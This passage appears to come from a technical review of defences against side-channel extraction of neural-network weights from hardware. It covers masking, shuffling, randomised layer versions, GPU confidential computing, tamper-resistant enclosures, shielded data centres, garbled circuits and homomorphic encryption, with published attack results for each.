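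Software masking can protect a device after its manufacturer has chosen the processor. In *ARMOR*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) use lookup tables to extract the sign bit, which speeds up the activation function and the final comparison. Their binarised network runs 42% faster than the best earlier masked software. They also found that some earlier masked operations gave wrong results and reduced the network's accuracy, so a manufacturer should check a masked network's answers as well as its leakage. The published code implements a network with one hidden layer of 512 units and counts clock cycles on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs. Those counts measure the time the protection adds on that processor, not the leakage on a microcontroller.

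### Supplying the random numbers

Masking uses random bits continuously. BoMaNet needs 73 per clock cycle and ModuloNET needs 96, although both have little arithmetic hardware. BoMaNet's random-bit generators take up 1,125 lookup tables, while the whole unprotected accelerator uses 1,833.

Larger accelerators could save some of this by splitting a value once and sending the shares to many units. Designers can also reuse a random bit in several places if the values involved never combine. With one such method, a masked 32-bit adder needs 27 random inputs instead of 259, and a tool that checks circuits for first-order leakage found none. Lee and colleagues caution that the security effects of reusing randomness need more study.

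The generator is also a single point of failure. If it stops and outputs only zeros, the shares are no longer random, but the network still gives correct answers, so nobody would notice from its behaviour. A product should test the generator at every start and not run if the test fails. The generator also has to resist measurement, since an attacker who can predict its output can remove the masks. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the MIT chip uses Trivium, a stream cipher designed for small circuits. The chip's designers built the cipher as a threshold implementation too.

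### Attacks that combine two values

MaskedNet, BoMaNet, ModuloNET, the MIT chip and *ARMOR* use first-order masking, so an attacker who combines measurements of both shares may still recover the secret. Dubey and colleagues' second-order attack on MaskedNet's activation function succeeded with about 3,700 traces, although a first-order attack had failed with 100,000.

They ran this attack on a low-noise board to show that their equipment was good enough. Noise hampers second-order attacks more than first-order ones, because combining two readings also combines their noise. In BoMaNet, a million traces of the full design didn't reveal second-order leakage, but 500,000 traces did when the team put 32 copies of one masked AND gate on the FPGA. First-order masking therefore suits a large, noisy chip better than a quiet microcontroller, where it needs added noise or a random order of operations.

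More shares would protect against higher-order attacks, but the computation needed for each multiplication grows with the square of the number of shares. Dubey and colleagues also cite research showing that simply extending a sound first-order design to higher orders can introduce new flaws.

Even first-order protection depends on operating conditions. Dubey and colleagues point out that high temperature, voltage or clock speed can make a masked FPGA circuit leak, because signals in neighbouring wires affect each other. Other researchers later found first-order leakage in ModuloNET itself when the FPGA was hot. An evaluator should therefore test a masked chip across its full permitted operating range, and the chip should shut down outside that range.

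### Floating-point numbers and large models

Masking relies on numbers that are evenly spaced and wrap around, and floating-point numbers have neither property. For example, suppose a chip splits a weight of 0.1 into two shares, 1,000 and −999.9. In 16-bit floating point, the gap between neighbouring numbers of this size is 0.5, so the chip rounds −999.9 to −1,000. The shares then add up to 0 instead of 0.1. Smaller random numbers would preserve more of the weight but hide it less well. Floating-point addition also has to shift one number to match the size of the other, and the size of the shift depends on the secret values.

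Converting a model to integers avoids this problem, and many accelerators for small devices need integers anyway. Language models use functions such as softmax, which are harder to mask than ReLU. They also multiply activations by other activations, so even a design that leaves the weights unmasked has to multiply two secret values. None of the masked designs above runs a language model or uses a GPU. Their measured overheads can't simply be applied to a server chip with thousands of multipliers, as Lee and colleagues warn.

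### Splitting the weights at decryption

MaskedNet, BoMaNet and ModuloNET keep all their weights in on-chip memory, so they don't need a decryption engine during inference. For BoMaNet, Dubey and colleagues assume that the weights reach this memory safely. Designers of a product with encrypted external memory can't assume this, because weights leave the decryption engine during every inference.

If the decryption engine outputs whole weights, masking starts too late to hide them. Suppose the engine writes the weight 11 (00001011 in binary) to a register that starts at zero. Three bits flip, and the same three flip in every inference because the weight never changes. An attacker who has learned from an identical device what three flips look like could narrow the weight down to the 56 bytes that contain three ones. Splitting the weight into 200 and 67 a cycle later doesn't undo this leak.

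The usual leakage test can miss the problem because it keeps the weights fixed, so writing a weight takes the same current in both sets of traces. The tests of MaskedNet and BoMaNet can also miss it, since both accelerators read whole weights from memory. ModuloNET's threat model excludes profiled attacks, which could exploit such a leak. A test that compares two sets of weights can detect the leak.

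With counter mode, a chip never has to produce the whole weight. A masked AES engine computes the keystream in shares and normally combines them at the end. If the engine leaves them separate, the chip can XOR the encrypted weight into one of them. In the earlier example, the weight of 11 (1011) has the keystream 1100, and the external memory holds 0111. The engine might output the keystream as the shares 1010 and 0110. XORing 0111 with 1010 gives 1101, and the other share stays 0110. These are Boolean shares of 11, and neither the weight nor the full keystream has appeared anywhere. The engine produces different keystream shares each time, so the weight's shares also change. An accelerator that uses arithmetic shares then has to convert them.

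The main obstacle to masking the computation is that hardened AES engines like the STM32N6's are slow. A masked accelerator needs masked decryption for the entire model. Reserving the hardened engine for long-lived keys therefore doesn't help, because the fast engine would still output weights that aren't split into shares. The hardened engine must also be able to output its results in shares, which a buyer should ask about.

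A chip that decrypts a small model once at start-up could keep it in its own memory as shares. This takes twice the space, so an accelerator with 1.8 MB of memory, like the STM32N6's, could hold at most 0.9 MB of weights. Before each inference, the chip would have to refresh the shares by adding a new random number to one and subtracting it from the other. With a random number of 50, for example, 200 and 67 become 250 and 17, which still add up to 11 modulo 256.

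## Randomising the order or the weights instead of masking

Masking takes more resources than many devices have, and a manufacturer that buys finished accelerators can't add masked circuits to them. Hiding takes fewer resources. The chip still computes with the real weights, but at unpredictable times, under more noise, or in circuits that draw almost the same current whatever the data. An attacker then needs more traces, but the traces still depend on the weights, so enough of them can generally overcome hiding, as Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Make Shuffling Great Again*. A designer has to estimate how many traces are enough and check that an attacker can't undo the randomisation.

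### Shuffling the multiplications

A sum of products comes out the same in any order, although floating-point rounding can change it slightly. With weights of 11, 4 and 7 and inputs of 5, 2 and 3, the running total goes from 55 to 63 to 84. If the chip starts with the third product, then does the first and second, the total goes from 21 to 76 to 84. Shuffling means choosing a new random order for every inference, so that an attacker doesn't know which weight the chip is using at a given moment. *CSI Neural Network* (2018), an early version of the microcontroller study by Batina and colleagues, proposed this as a defence.

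If a sum has $n$ products, a particular weight comes up at a particular moment in about one trace out of $n$. The correlation shrinks by a factor of $n$, and the number of traces needed grows by $n^2$, a rule that Dubey and colleagues also use. Suppose 300 traces were enough without shuffling and the device runs 30 inferences per second:

| Products in the sum | Increase | Traces needed | Recording time |
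|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 81 times | 24,300 | 14 minutes |
| 16 | 256 times | 76,800 | 43 minutes |
| 100 | 10,000 times | 3 million | 28 hours |
| 784 | 614,656 times | 184 million | 71 days |

These rough estimates may be too low, because shuffling also scrambles the running totals that most attacks rely on predicting, or too high, because an attacker might combine information from several moments.

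*BlackJack* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023) claims far more protection, because it assumes that an attacker needs a trace for every possible order. For 64 weights that means about $10^{89}$ traces, which would take $4 \times 10^{78}$ years to record at 1,000 traces per second. But the number of possible orders doesn't measure security, because correlation analysis needs only enough traces in which the weight comes up at the right moment. The paper's own attack on the unprotected chip took 100 traces, so the $n^2$ rule gives about 410,000, or seven minutes of recording at the same speed, though the true figure could be higher.

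### What limits shuffling

The protection from shuffling depends most on how many positions each operation can take. AES has only 16 similar operations to shuffle, while the largest sums in the *BlackJack* networks have 5,670 products. But a 3-by-3 filter applied to a greyscale image sums only nine products, and filters like this are common in the first layer, where attacks usually start.

The order also has to stay secret. Software usually shuffles with the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which goes through a list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen one. Ganesan and colleagues found that a division operation in this algorithm leaks the chosen positions, so an attacker can undo the shuffling. They moved the shuffling into a small hardware unit inside the processor, which increased the chip's area by 2.46%, its power use by 3.28% and the running time by 0.56%.

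Puškáč and colleagues instead repaired the software by masking the random number during the step that leaks. On an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller, this makes inference 4% to 10% slower than with no protection. They tested it on a tiny network whose first layer has seven inputs. An attack that needed a few hundred traces on the unprotected version recovered only the weight's sign from 50,000 traces on the protected one. The rule predicts that the attack would need 49 times as many traces as before, or roughly 10,000 to 25,000, so the protection did better than predicted. The test used one type of attack on a few weights, so it doesn't show that the rule underestimates the protection in general. The traces still revealed the number of layers and units, because shuffling doesn't hide the architecture.

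Even with a good source of random bits, the time taken to choose a random position can vary. To pick evenly from 100 positions, for example, a program may draw a number from 0 to 127 and draw again if it is 100 or more. Dubey and colleagues warn that this variation could open a timing side channel. According to *CSI Neural Network*, the true random number generator that both shuffling and masking need also typically takes up a lot of chip area and reduces speed.

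Shuffling relies on the chip doing multiplications one at a time. Kurian and colleagues consider it incompatible with GPUs and TPUs, which do many at once.

### PermuteV

*PermuteV* (Narkthong and Xu, 2025) builds shuffling into a general-purpose processor core. It adds a circuit to Ibex, an open-source RISC-V core, that supplies the steps of a loop in random order. A modified compiler produces programs that use this circuit, so developers don't have to change their code.

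Completely shuffling a loop of a thousand steps would take a large circuit and make the processor jump around in memory. PermuteV therefore picks a random starting point and shuffles only within blocks of four or eight steps. In a loop of 16 steps, it might do steps 3 to 6 in random order, then steps 7 to 10, and so on, wrapping around from the last step to the first. Over many runs, each step is about equally likely to come at any position.

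On an FPGA, the protected system needs 4.1% more lookup tables with blocks of four and 6.4% more with blocks of eight. Narkthong and Xu call the extra running time negligible because the loop contains the same number of instructions as before, but they do not report a measurement. ShuffleV, an earlier design that shuffles instructions without help from the compiler, slowed programs by 13.7% to 41.8%.

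The security tests used one million traces and covered single loops of 16 to 64 multiply-accumulates, not a whole network. Narkthong and Xu give detailed results for the 16-step loop, where shuffling protects least. On the original core, recovering a weight took between 22 and about 1,100 traces. On PermuteV, an attacker who had to recover the weights in order got only the first one. Recovering that weight took 50,000 traces with blocks of four, close to the 54,500 that the rule predicts from the 213 traces needed on the original core, but only about 5,200 with blocks of eight. Larger blocks should protect better, and the paper doesn't explain why they didn't here.

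In a harsher test, an attacker who already knew all the earlier weights recovered 10 of the 16 weights with blocks of four and 4 with blocks of eight. The last weight took only about 1,100 traces with blocks of four and 2,200 with blocks of eight, because the final total is the same in any order and shuffling can't hide it. Longer loops were safer, and from 48 steps onwards both block sizes protected equally well.

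Narkthong and Xu used a simple pseudorandom generator that always starts from the same seed, and they regard their results as a lower bound for better generators. A product should not use a fixed seed, since the generator could then produce the same sequence of orders after every restart.

### Several versions of each layer on the Edge TPU

Google's Edge TPU can't shuffle its multiplications, and users can't change the hardware, so Kurian and colleagues vary the weights instead, which requires only a different training method. Training produces several versions of each layer. For each small batch of examples, the training program picks one version of every layer at random and updates only those, so each version learns to work with all versions of the neighbouring layers. An extra term in the training objective penalises similarity between the versions. For every inference, the device picks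 one version of each layer at random.

The Edge TPU doesn't support conditional instructions, so it selects a version of a weight by multiplication. If the three versions are 11, 14 and 9, and the device has picked the second, the chip computes 11 × 0 + 14 × 1 + 9 × 0 = 14. For convolutional layers the compiler requires fixed weights, so the chip computes the layer with every version, in random order, and keeps one result.

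Kurian and colleagues judge the defence with TVLA, the leakage test that compares traces for fixed and random inputs. For two versions, they derive

$$t \approx \frac{K}{\sqrt{C\,d^2 + C_0}}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two versions, $K$ is the difference between the average readings, $C_0$ stands for noise and varying inputs, and $C$ is a constant. Switching between versions spreads the readings more widely, which lowers $t$, but it leaves $K$ almost unchanged. The leak is therefore still there, under more noise.

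| Network | Versions | Traces | Peak t, first layer | Peak t, second layer | Inference time | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network for handwritten digits | 2 | 100,000 | 155 → 152 | 312 → 101 | 3.4 times | 2.3 times |
| Convolutional network for small images | 2 | 20,000 | 207 → 186 | 542 → 280 | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| EfficientNet, first two layers protected | 3 | 20,000 | 511 → 146 | 285 → 146 | 3.2 times | 1.04 times |

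Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in most configurations and fell by 1.3 points in the worst. The t-scores fell but stayed far above the threshold of 4.5. Because $t$ grows with the square root of the number of traces, lowering it from 312 to 101 means that reaching the same t-score takes about 9.5 times as many traces.

A more extreme configuration, with eight versions much further apart, brought t below 4.5 for most of the digit network's second layer, although the peak stayed slightly above. The first layer still peaked at 42. The paper's claim about "the majority of a neural network" rests on the second-layer result, which comes from 20,000 traces. With 100,000, the same leak would give a t about 2.2 times as high.

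Kurian and colleagues attribute the high scores in the first layer to the inputs, which the defence doesn't protect. This is plausible, but it means the test can't show how well the defence protects that layer's weights. A test with two different sets of weights would be more informative.

Security grows quadratically with the distance $d$, not with the number of versions, although the paper states that it "improves quadratically" while time and size grow linearly with the number of versions. For $V$ versions, the formula multiplies the distance term by $(V-1)/V$, apart from a constant. This factor is 1/2 for two versions and 7/8 for eight, and it never exceeds 1. In the digit network's second layer, the closest versions also got closer together as more were added. A manufacturer would therefore gain more from two or three very different versions than from eight similar ones.

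Kurian and colleagues did not try to recover any weights from the protected models, so it remains unknown how many traces an attack would take. They point out that a network with $L$ layers and $V$ versions of each layer has $V^L$ possible combinations. However, training makes every combination work, so a thief would need only one version of each layer. The defence's main advantage is that companies can add it to chips already on the market, if they can accept inference that takes about three times as long.

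### Skipping operations, and Double Strike

*MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for microcontrollers designed to add almost no overhead. Image-recognition networks tolerate missing pixels, so the defence skips random pixels in the first layer, along with the multiplications that use them. To preserve accuracy, it identifies the most important pixels beforehand and never skips those. It leaves the later layers unchanged because an attacker normally has to recover the first layer before the next.

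Every skipped multiplication makes the later ones happen earlier. If the chip skips each pixel with a probability of one half, Ding and colleagues estimate that recovering the $j$-th weight takes $4^j$ times as many traces, which is more than 1,000 times as many by the fifth weight. Measurements of the signal strength on a Cortex-M4 agreed with their formula. In MobileNetV2, a compact image-recognition network, they always kept 40% of the pixels and skipped half of the rest at random. This added 0.61% to the running time and lowered accuracy by 1.72%.

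Ding and colleagues also considered an attacker who could combine the leakage from many different sequences of skipped operations. Against this attacker, the factor would reach 1,000 only around the 160th weight. They treated this attack as purely theoretical, and noted that most of the 864 weights in MobileNetV2's first layer would still be safe.

Both estimates assume that the attacker can't tell which multiplications the chip has skipped. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real et al., January 2026) showed that this assumption was wrong. A processor does different work when it skips an operation than when it carries one out, and the difference is visible in the traces.

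The original code wasn't public, so Casalino and colleagues wrote their own version from the description and ran it on a Cortex-M4. Their network had five units in its first layer, and they targeted weights near the start of each. Ordinary correlation analysis recovered 3 of the 25 important weights, so the defence worked against an attacker who didn't account for it. Their own attack recovered 24 of the 25 with fewer than 50,000 traces. The remaining weight had also resisted the attack on the unprotected network. For each weight, they assumed that the attacker already knew the earlier ones, so the experiment doesn't show recovery of a complete layer, but it does show that their attack avoided the exponential increase in traces.

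The deeper problem is that the defence treats weights differently according to their importance, and never skips the ones the network depends on most. Casalino and colleagues describe an improved version, which they didn't test, without the program branches that reveal information. They argue that it would fail too, because skipping a multiplication would still look different from doing one. They advise designers to choose the implementation carefully, especially where the program branches, and to know how the particular processor leaks. On the processor they used, a weight sometimes leaked during the next multiplication instead of its own. They leave a safer design to future work.

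The 2021 survey *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* reported no known attack on a network with side-channel protection. Since then, researchers have defeated both software shuffling and random skipping by measuring the random choices. An evaluator should therefore test directly whether those choices leak, by recording two sets of traces with the same weights and inputs but different orders, versions or skipped operations. If the sets differ, an attacker may be able to recover the choices. The published tests of the Edge TPU defence don't show whether its random choices leak.

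### Noise, constant-power logic and shielding

A noise generator is a circuit that switches at random to disturb the measurements. If its bits switch independently, the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the number of bits, and the standard formulas predict that the number of traces an attack needs grows at the same rate. A generator ten times as large would therefore use ten times the power and increase the number of traces needed by a factor of about ten. Shuffling a sum of 100 products increases that number by a factor of 10,000 and adds only a few per cent to the running time, so noise is a poor first choice where shuffling is possible. Random delays also blur the traces, but Casalino and colleagues cite several earlier studies that removed such delays from recordings of ciphers.

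Constant-power logic computes every bit together with its opposite, as MaskedNet did for its sign bit, so that one of the two wires always switches. This needs roughly twice the wiring and logic, and some leakage remains, as it did in MaskedNet, because the two wires never match perfectly. Other researchers have designed constant-power logic for whole arrays of multipliers, as well as circuits that keep changing their clock frequency. Kurian and colleagues note that these defences require custom chips or FPGAs.

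*Kraken* proposes metal shielding against measurements from a distance but doesn't test it. Shielding suits servers in a guarded building better than devices in customers' hands, and it doesn't protect against power measurements.

### When hiding is enough

Hiding alone is a reasonable choice for a microcontroller that runs a network with long sums, if the model isn't worth months of measurements to an attacker. The designer should estimate how long an attack would take from the shortest sum in the network, since an attacker might need minutes to break a layer with nine products per sum and weeks to break one with 784. Hiding is also the only practical option for many chips already in use. In both cases, the manufacturer should assume that attackers know about the defence and will look for the random choices.

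A valuable model on a device that customers can open should have masking as well as shuffling. Dubey and colleagues recommend adding shuffling to a first-order masked accelerator because it makes second-order attacks harder. Masking protects values that shuffling can't hide, such as the final total, and shuffling makes up for the low noise of a small chip.

Combining masking with shuffling does not guarantee protection. Ngo, Dubrova and Johansson (2023), in *A side-channel attack on a masked and shuffled software implementation of Saber*, recovered keys from software that used both first-order masking and shuffling to protect Saber, a scheme for exchanging cryptographic keys. They trained neural networks to recognise the leakage and obtained a session key from 257 measurements, each repeated a number of times that depended on the implementation. There is less experience with using the combination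 to protect neural networks, and Puškáč and colleagues list it as future work. A manufacturer that uses both should therefore run the leakage tests with each protection switched off in turn, to measure how much each contributes on its chip.

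## Processing weights inside a protected boundary

Masking and hiding change how a chip computes. A company can also control who gets near the chip, or avoid giving it readable weights. Vendors sell many products for "secure processing", which can mean blocking access to the data on a chip, preventing people from measuring the chip, or computing with weights that stay unreadable throughout. GPUs with confidential computing, the best-known example, block access but do little to prevent measurement.

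### Memory on the chip and in its package

Keeping weights on the chip prevents anyone from intercepting them on a bus, but few models are small enough to fit there. Data can also leave an imprint in the cells of SRAM, the usual on-chip memory, and Lee and colleagues describe research in which a secret leaked this way. The research used a general-purpose processor, but the weakness matters for weights in particular because they may sit in the same cells for years. Moving or inverting the stored bits from time to time should reduce the effect.

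High-bandwidth memory holds far more, and an attacker would have to open the accelerator's package to reach the memory's wires. This makes the attack harder, but the stored weights are still readable.

### How confidential computing works on a GPU

Confidential computing runs a program in a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's owner and operating system can't read. Anthropic has published design principles for using it in inference, to protect the users' data, the model or both. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes how it works on NVIDIA's H100:

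1. The server's main processor starts a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the rest of the server can't read. This takes a processor with a suitable feature, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP.
2. The virtual machine checks that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware. The GPU proves its identity with a private key that NVIDIA burned into its fuses.
3. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a temporary key.
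4. The virtual machine encrypts the weights and puts them in a shared buffer. The GPU copies them into its own memory, decrypts them and computes with them.

The encryption is AES-GCM, which combines counter mode with an authentication tag. Both sides also count the messages, so the GPU rejects a replayed one.

The GPU clears its memory when it enters or leaves this mode, so the next customer can't read the previous customer's data. This is a real risk on shared hardware. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read another's data from GPU memory.

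Trusted execution protects the weights only if the approved program can't reveal them. RAND recommends that the environment create the encryption key itself, run only audited and signed code, and output only the model's response. An attacker may still be able to extract data by combining several permitted operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) states that current products have no mechanism to prevent this. One remedy it suggests is to allow only a small set of larger operations that have been checked individually and in combination.

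### What NVIDIA covers and excludes

NVIDIA aims to stop "basic physical attacks", such as attaching recording devices to DDR memory or to the PCIe bus, which connects the processor to the GPU. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". Nertney's section on side channels covers management ports, debugging ports and performance counters, but not power draw or electromagnetic emissions.

The promised protection of DDR memory depends on the server's main processor, which encrypts that memory, but the TEE.fail researchers recovered keys despite such encryption. A company that sends its weights to a GPU this way therefore also relies on the processor. Thiergart and colleagues say this is still true of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, whose memory isolation and code checks depend on the processor's trusted environment. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting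 the processor.

NVIDIA's documents are less clear about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted:

- For the H100, Nertney describes the GPU copying data into its internal memory and decrypting it, which suggests that the weights are readable there. But another sentence mentions keys for encrypting "GPU memories" without explaining where they apply. Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential computing software, writes that everything inside the GPU runs in plaintext once the inputs are decrypted.
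- For the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, NVIDIA's release notes state that traffic between the GPU and its external video memory is encrypted. This card's memory chips sit outside the GPU's package, so the statement doesn't settle the matter for Blackwell models with high-bandwidth memory.

Until NVIDIA gives a clear answer for a particular GPU, a company should assume that the weights are unencrypted in high-bandwidth memory.

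Outsiders have had trouble checking the system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) calls the public information "fragmented and incomplete". The researchers experimented with the one open-source component, the driver module, and had to speculate about parts they couldn't test. They found security weaknesses and reported them to NVIDIA.

### Why isolation from software doesn't reduce emissions

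Confidential mode stops the server's operating system from reading the weights, but the GPU still multiplies them unencrypted, so the same bits flip as with the mode off. The only difference in the current the GPU draws comes from the encryption circuits at its edge. For a large model, those circuits may not add much noise, because the weights can stay in GPU memory after loading and be reused without passing through them again.

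Confidential mode blocks some measurements an attacker could make through software. It turns off performance counters and limits the management ports to anonymous information about the card's health. Nertney doesn't specify whether that information includes power readings, so a buyer should ask. NVIDIA also offers a developer mode that leaves performance counters on, and a company shouldn't send valuable weights to a GPU in that mode.

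### A chip that masks, decrypts and makes its own key

An accelerator can combine protection on the bus with protection against measurement. In April 2024, Ashok, Maji and colleagues presented what they describe as the first in-memory computing block with both protections (*A Secure Digital In-Memory Compute (IMC) Macro*). In-memory computing does the multiplications inside the memory that holds the weights, which saves the energy of moving them. But the block can't hold a whole model, so it has to keep fetching weights from outside.

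The design, from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, has three protections:

- It splits data into random Boolean shares and computes on those.
- A lightweight cipher next to the memory decrypts the weights as they arrive.
- The chip derives its key from tiny manufacturing differences between its circuits. Two copies of the same design produce different keys, and an attacker can't find the key by reading a fuse.

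This kind of key complicates manufacturing because every chip needs its own encrypted copy of the weights. The circuit must also produce exactly the same key each time, even though temperature and age slightly change how transistors behave.

In *Keep It to Yourself*, an article about the chip, Bild reports that the team recovered hidden data from an unprotected chip after about 5,000 attempts but failed on the protected one after millions. If an attempt means one trace, the protection raised the number needed at least several hundredfold. The designers carried out the attack themselves, and Bild doesn't mention its order, so a buyer would need to know whether they tried combining measurements of several shares.

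Bild calls the overhead minimal but adds, without giving figures, that the chip is larger, more expensive, and somewhat slower and less energy-efficient. *Digital In-Memory Compute for Machine Learning Applications with Input and Model Security* (Kochar and Ashok, 2025) presents a related design that computes without random bits and makes the key with circuits already in the memory. This could remove much of the overhead of supplying random numbers. The initial shares still have to be random, so the design presumably saves only the fresh randomness that other masked circuits use during the computation.

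### Enclosures that detect tampering

Banks and certificate authorities keep important keys in hardware security modules, which use a key on request but never reveal it. Some modules have an enclosure lined with a mesh of fine wires. If someone drills through the mesh, the circuit breaks and the module erases its keys.

RAND recommends similar devices for the most valuable AI models. The device would run the model and allow limited further training, but the weights would exist only inside it, and it would have no function for exporting them. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. RAND also calls for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, which must be a mistake, since that standard has only four levels.

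Erasing a 16-byte key takes almost no time, but an accelerator may also hold many gigabytes of unencrypted weights. The enclosure therefore has to cover both the key and the memory, and the device has to erase both before an intruder can reach them. Thiergart and colleagues require tamper protection for the computing cores and for accelerator memory wherever data is unencrypted.

An enclosure doesn't stop all measurements. An attacker can still measure the current in the supply cable, which varies with the computation unless the device filters it. Magnetic fields can also pass through thin covers. For a camera or drone, the enclosure adds weight and cost, makes repairs harder, and needs a small battery so that it can respond to tampering while the device is switched off. It is most useful together with masking, since it keeps an attacker from making close measurements of one part of the chip.

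### Guarded and shielded rooms

A data centre can keep attackers at a distance, where signals are weaker. RAND defines five levels of security, the highest of which should plausibly withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. At level 4, equipment that handles weights must not share a room with untrusted devices or stand near a thin wall that borders an untrusted space. Level 5 requires protection equivalent to that of a room for top-secret information, with armed guards, no one working alone, and frequent inspections for drill holes, hidden devices and replaced cables.

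Thiergart's team is turning level 5 into a standard. Their first draft requires filtered power and shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels between 1 kHz and 10 GHz. This reduces electromagnetic field strength by a factor of 100,000.

An attack on a signal that much weaker could need up to $10^{10}$ times as many traces, by the correlation formulas used earlier. In the *Kraken* experiment at one metre, two of three weights were still undecided after 2 million traces. Behind such a shield, the same result could take $2 \times 10^{16}$ traces, or more than 600,000 years at 1,000 traces per second. The true factor would be smaller if most of the noise came from inside the rack, because the shield would weaken that noise too. An open door, an unfiltered cable or a device inside the rack would bypass the shield, so the draft combines it with guards and controlled access.

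Ordinary data centres rarely have this protection. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions outside classified settings. The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) leaves the building and its physical infrastructure to a separate project. In 2024, RAND judged that level 5 was impossible to reach at the time. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029.

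### How serious the threat is for the largest models

RAND reports that many consider it infeasible to extract all the weights of a frontier model through a side channel, because the model is very large and side channels carry little data. RAND is more worried about side channels leaking keys, which are tiny by comparison. The experts it interviewed disagreed widely about side-channel attacks in general.

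Smaller secrets take far less time to leak, as a calculation about a different threat shows. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* covers hidden equipment that secretly sends data out of a data centre. At 5 kilobits per second, sending a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take more than three years, but sending 65,536 secret 8-bit LoRA weights would take under two minutes, and sending a 128-bit key would take about a fortieth of a second.

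This reasoning suits a hidden transmitter better than correlation analysis. A transmitter sends one weight after another, but each trace of a chip can contain information about every weight the chip used during the recording, so the attacker can analyse the same traces for many weights. If every trace covers all of a model's layers, the model's size can't protect it in the same way. The attacker is instead limited mainly by noise, computing power and the ability to separate overlapping operations. The simulations by Qaiss and colleagues suggest that these limits are severe for large models, but they can change with better methods.

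For the same reason, limiting network traffic doesn't solve the problem. RAND and Thiergart's team both propose restricting how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This would slow down a thief who copies files, but not one who picks up leaked emissions with an antenna, which doesn't require the network. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later paper by Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, still lists leaked emissions among the ways to attack a model.

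### Garbled circuits

With a garbled circuit, a device can compute a result while the numbers inside the computation stay hidden from it. A garbler, who has the weights, prepares the computation, and the device, called the evaluator, carries it out.

The garbler writes the network as a circuit of simple logic gates and gives every wire two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. Real labels have 128 bits, but short numbers are enough to show how an AND gate works:

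| Wire | Label for 0 | Label for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight bit | 17 | 52 |
| Input bit | 38 | 91 |
| Output bit | 64 | 23 |

For each combination of weight bit and input bit, the garbler encrypts the correct output label, using the two matching labels as the key. The labels 52 and 91, for example, unlock 23, because 1 AND 1 is 1. The other three combinations unlock 64. The garbler shuffles the four encrypted entries and sends them to the device.

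If both bits are 1, the device has the labels 52 and 91. It can decrypt only one entry, which gives it the label 23 to pass to the next gate. It doesn't know which bit each label stands for. The device gets the labels for its own inputs through a protocol that keeps those inputs secret from the garbler. At the end, the garbler reveals what the final labels mean, so the device can read the answer but none of the weights.

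Someone who measures the device sees activity that depends on random labels. The garbler has to choose new labels for every inference, or an attacker could average many traces of the same labels and compare how the traces change with different inputs. The garbler must also run somewhere safe, such as the manufacturer's server, because it handles the real weights and would leak them if it ran on the same chip.

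In 2022, Hashemi, Roy and colleagues applied this idea in HWGN2, a neural network accelerator on an FPGA. It runs the garbled computation on a small processor, so it uses up to 62.5 times less logic and 66 times less memory than earlier designs, but it requires more communication. They used TVLA to check its power draw and electromagnetic emissions for leakage.

The main obstacle is the amount of data. With a common optimisation, XOR gates need no table and each AND gate needs 32 bytes. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and adding the product to a 32-bit total takes about 150 AND gates, or 4,800 bytes. A small network with a million multiply-accumulates would need about 4.8 GB of new tables for every inference. The device must also do about two AES operations per AND gate. At one AES operation per clock cycle, a single multiply-accumulate would take about 300 cycles. The STM32N6's accelerator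 can do 86,400 multiply-accumulates in the same number of cycles. More efficient circuits would narrow the gap, but not enough for a camera that processes 30 images per second.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets an accelerator calculate with an encrypted weight and produce an encrypted result, without ever holding either number unencrypted. In a toy version, suppose the secret key is 1,001. To encrypt a weight of 11, the owner adds a random multiple of the key, such as 7 × 1,001, and gets 7,018. The accelerator multiplies this by an input of 5 and gets 35,090. Whoever has the key divides by 1,001 and keeps the remainder, 55, which is 11 × 5.

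This version would be easy to break, because anyone who knew a few of the original numbers could work out the key. Real schemes add a small random error to each encrypted number. The errors grow with every operation, especially multiplication, and eventually make the result unreadable, so a deep network needs a computationally intensive step to reduce them. Functions such as ReLU are also hard to compute on encrypted numbers, so designers often replace them with approximations made of additions and multiplications.

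If the accelerator computes directly on encrypted weights, an attacker who measures it can learn only the encrypted weights, which are useless without the key. Unlike masking, this method doesn't require new randomness for every inference. But the result is also encrypted, and the device can't act on it until it is decrypted. If the device has the key, the same key can decrypt the weights, and the device may leak it while using it. If only the manufacturer has the key, a camera has to send every result to the manufacturer for decryption. It would usually be simpler to run the whole model on the manufacturer's server.

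Most work on homomorphic inference aims to protect the customer's data rather than the model's weights. The customer encrypts their inputs and keeps the key, while the server computes with readable weights. The server's power draw may still depend on those weights, so a product described as "homomorphic" doesn't necessarily protect the model.

Homomorphic inference on ordinary processors typically takes thousands of times as long as normal inference, and often far longer. The slowdown depends on the scheme, the depth of the network and the number of inputs processed at once. Specialized chips do this work much faster, but a normal accelerator remains the only practical way to run a large model at full speed.

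### Comparing the options

| Option | What it hides | From whom | Cost | How far tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored on the chip | Weights in transit | People with access to the bus | Limits the size of the model | In commercial use |
| GPU confidential computing | Data on the bus and in GPU memory | The server's owner, other software and simple bus probes | A suitable processor; slower transfers | In commercial use; outsiders have tested some parts |
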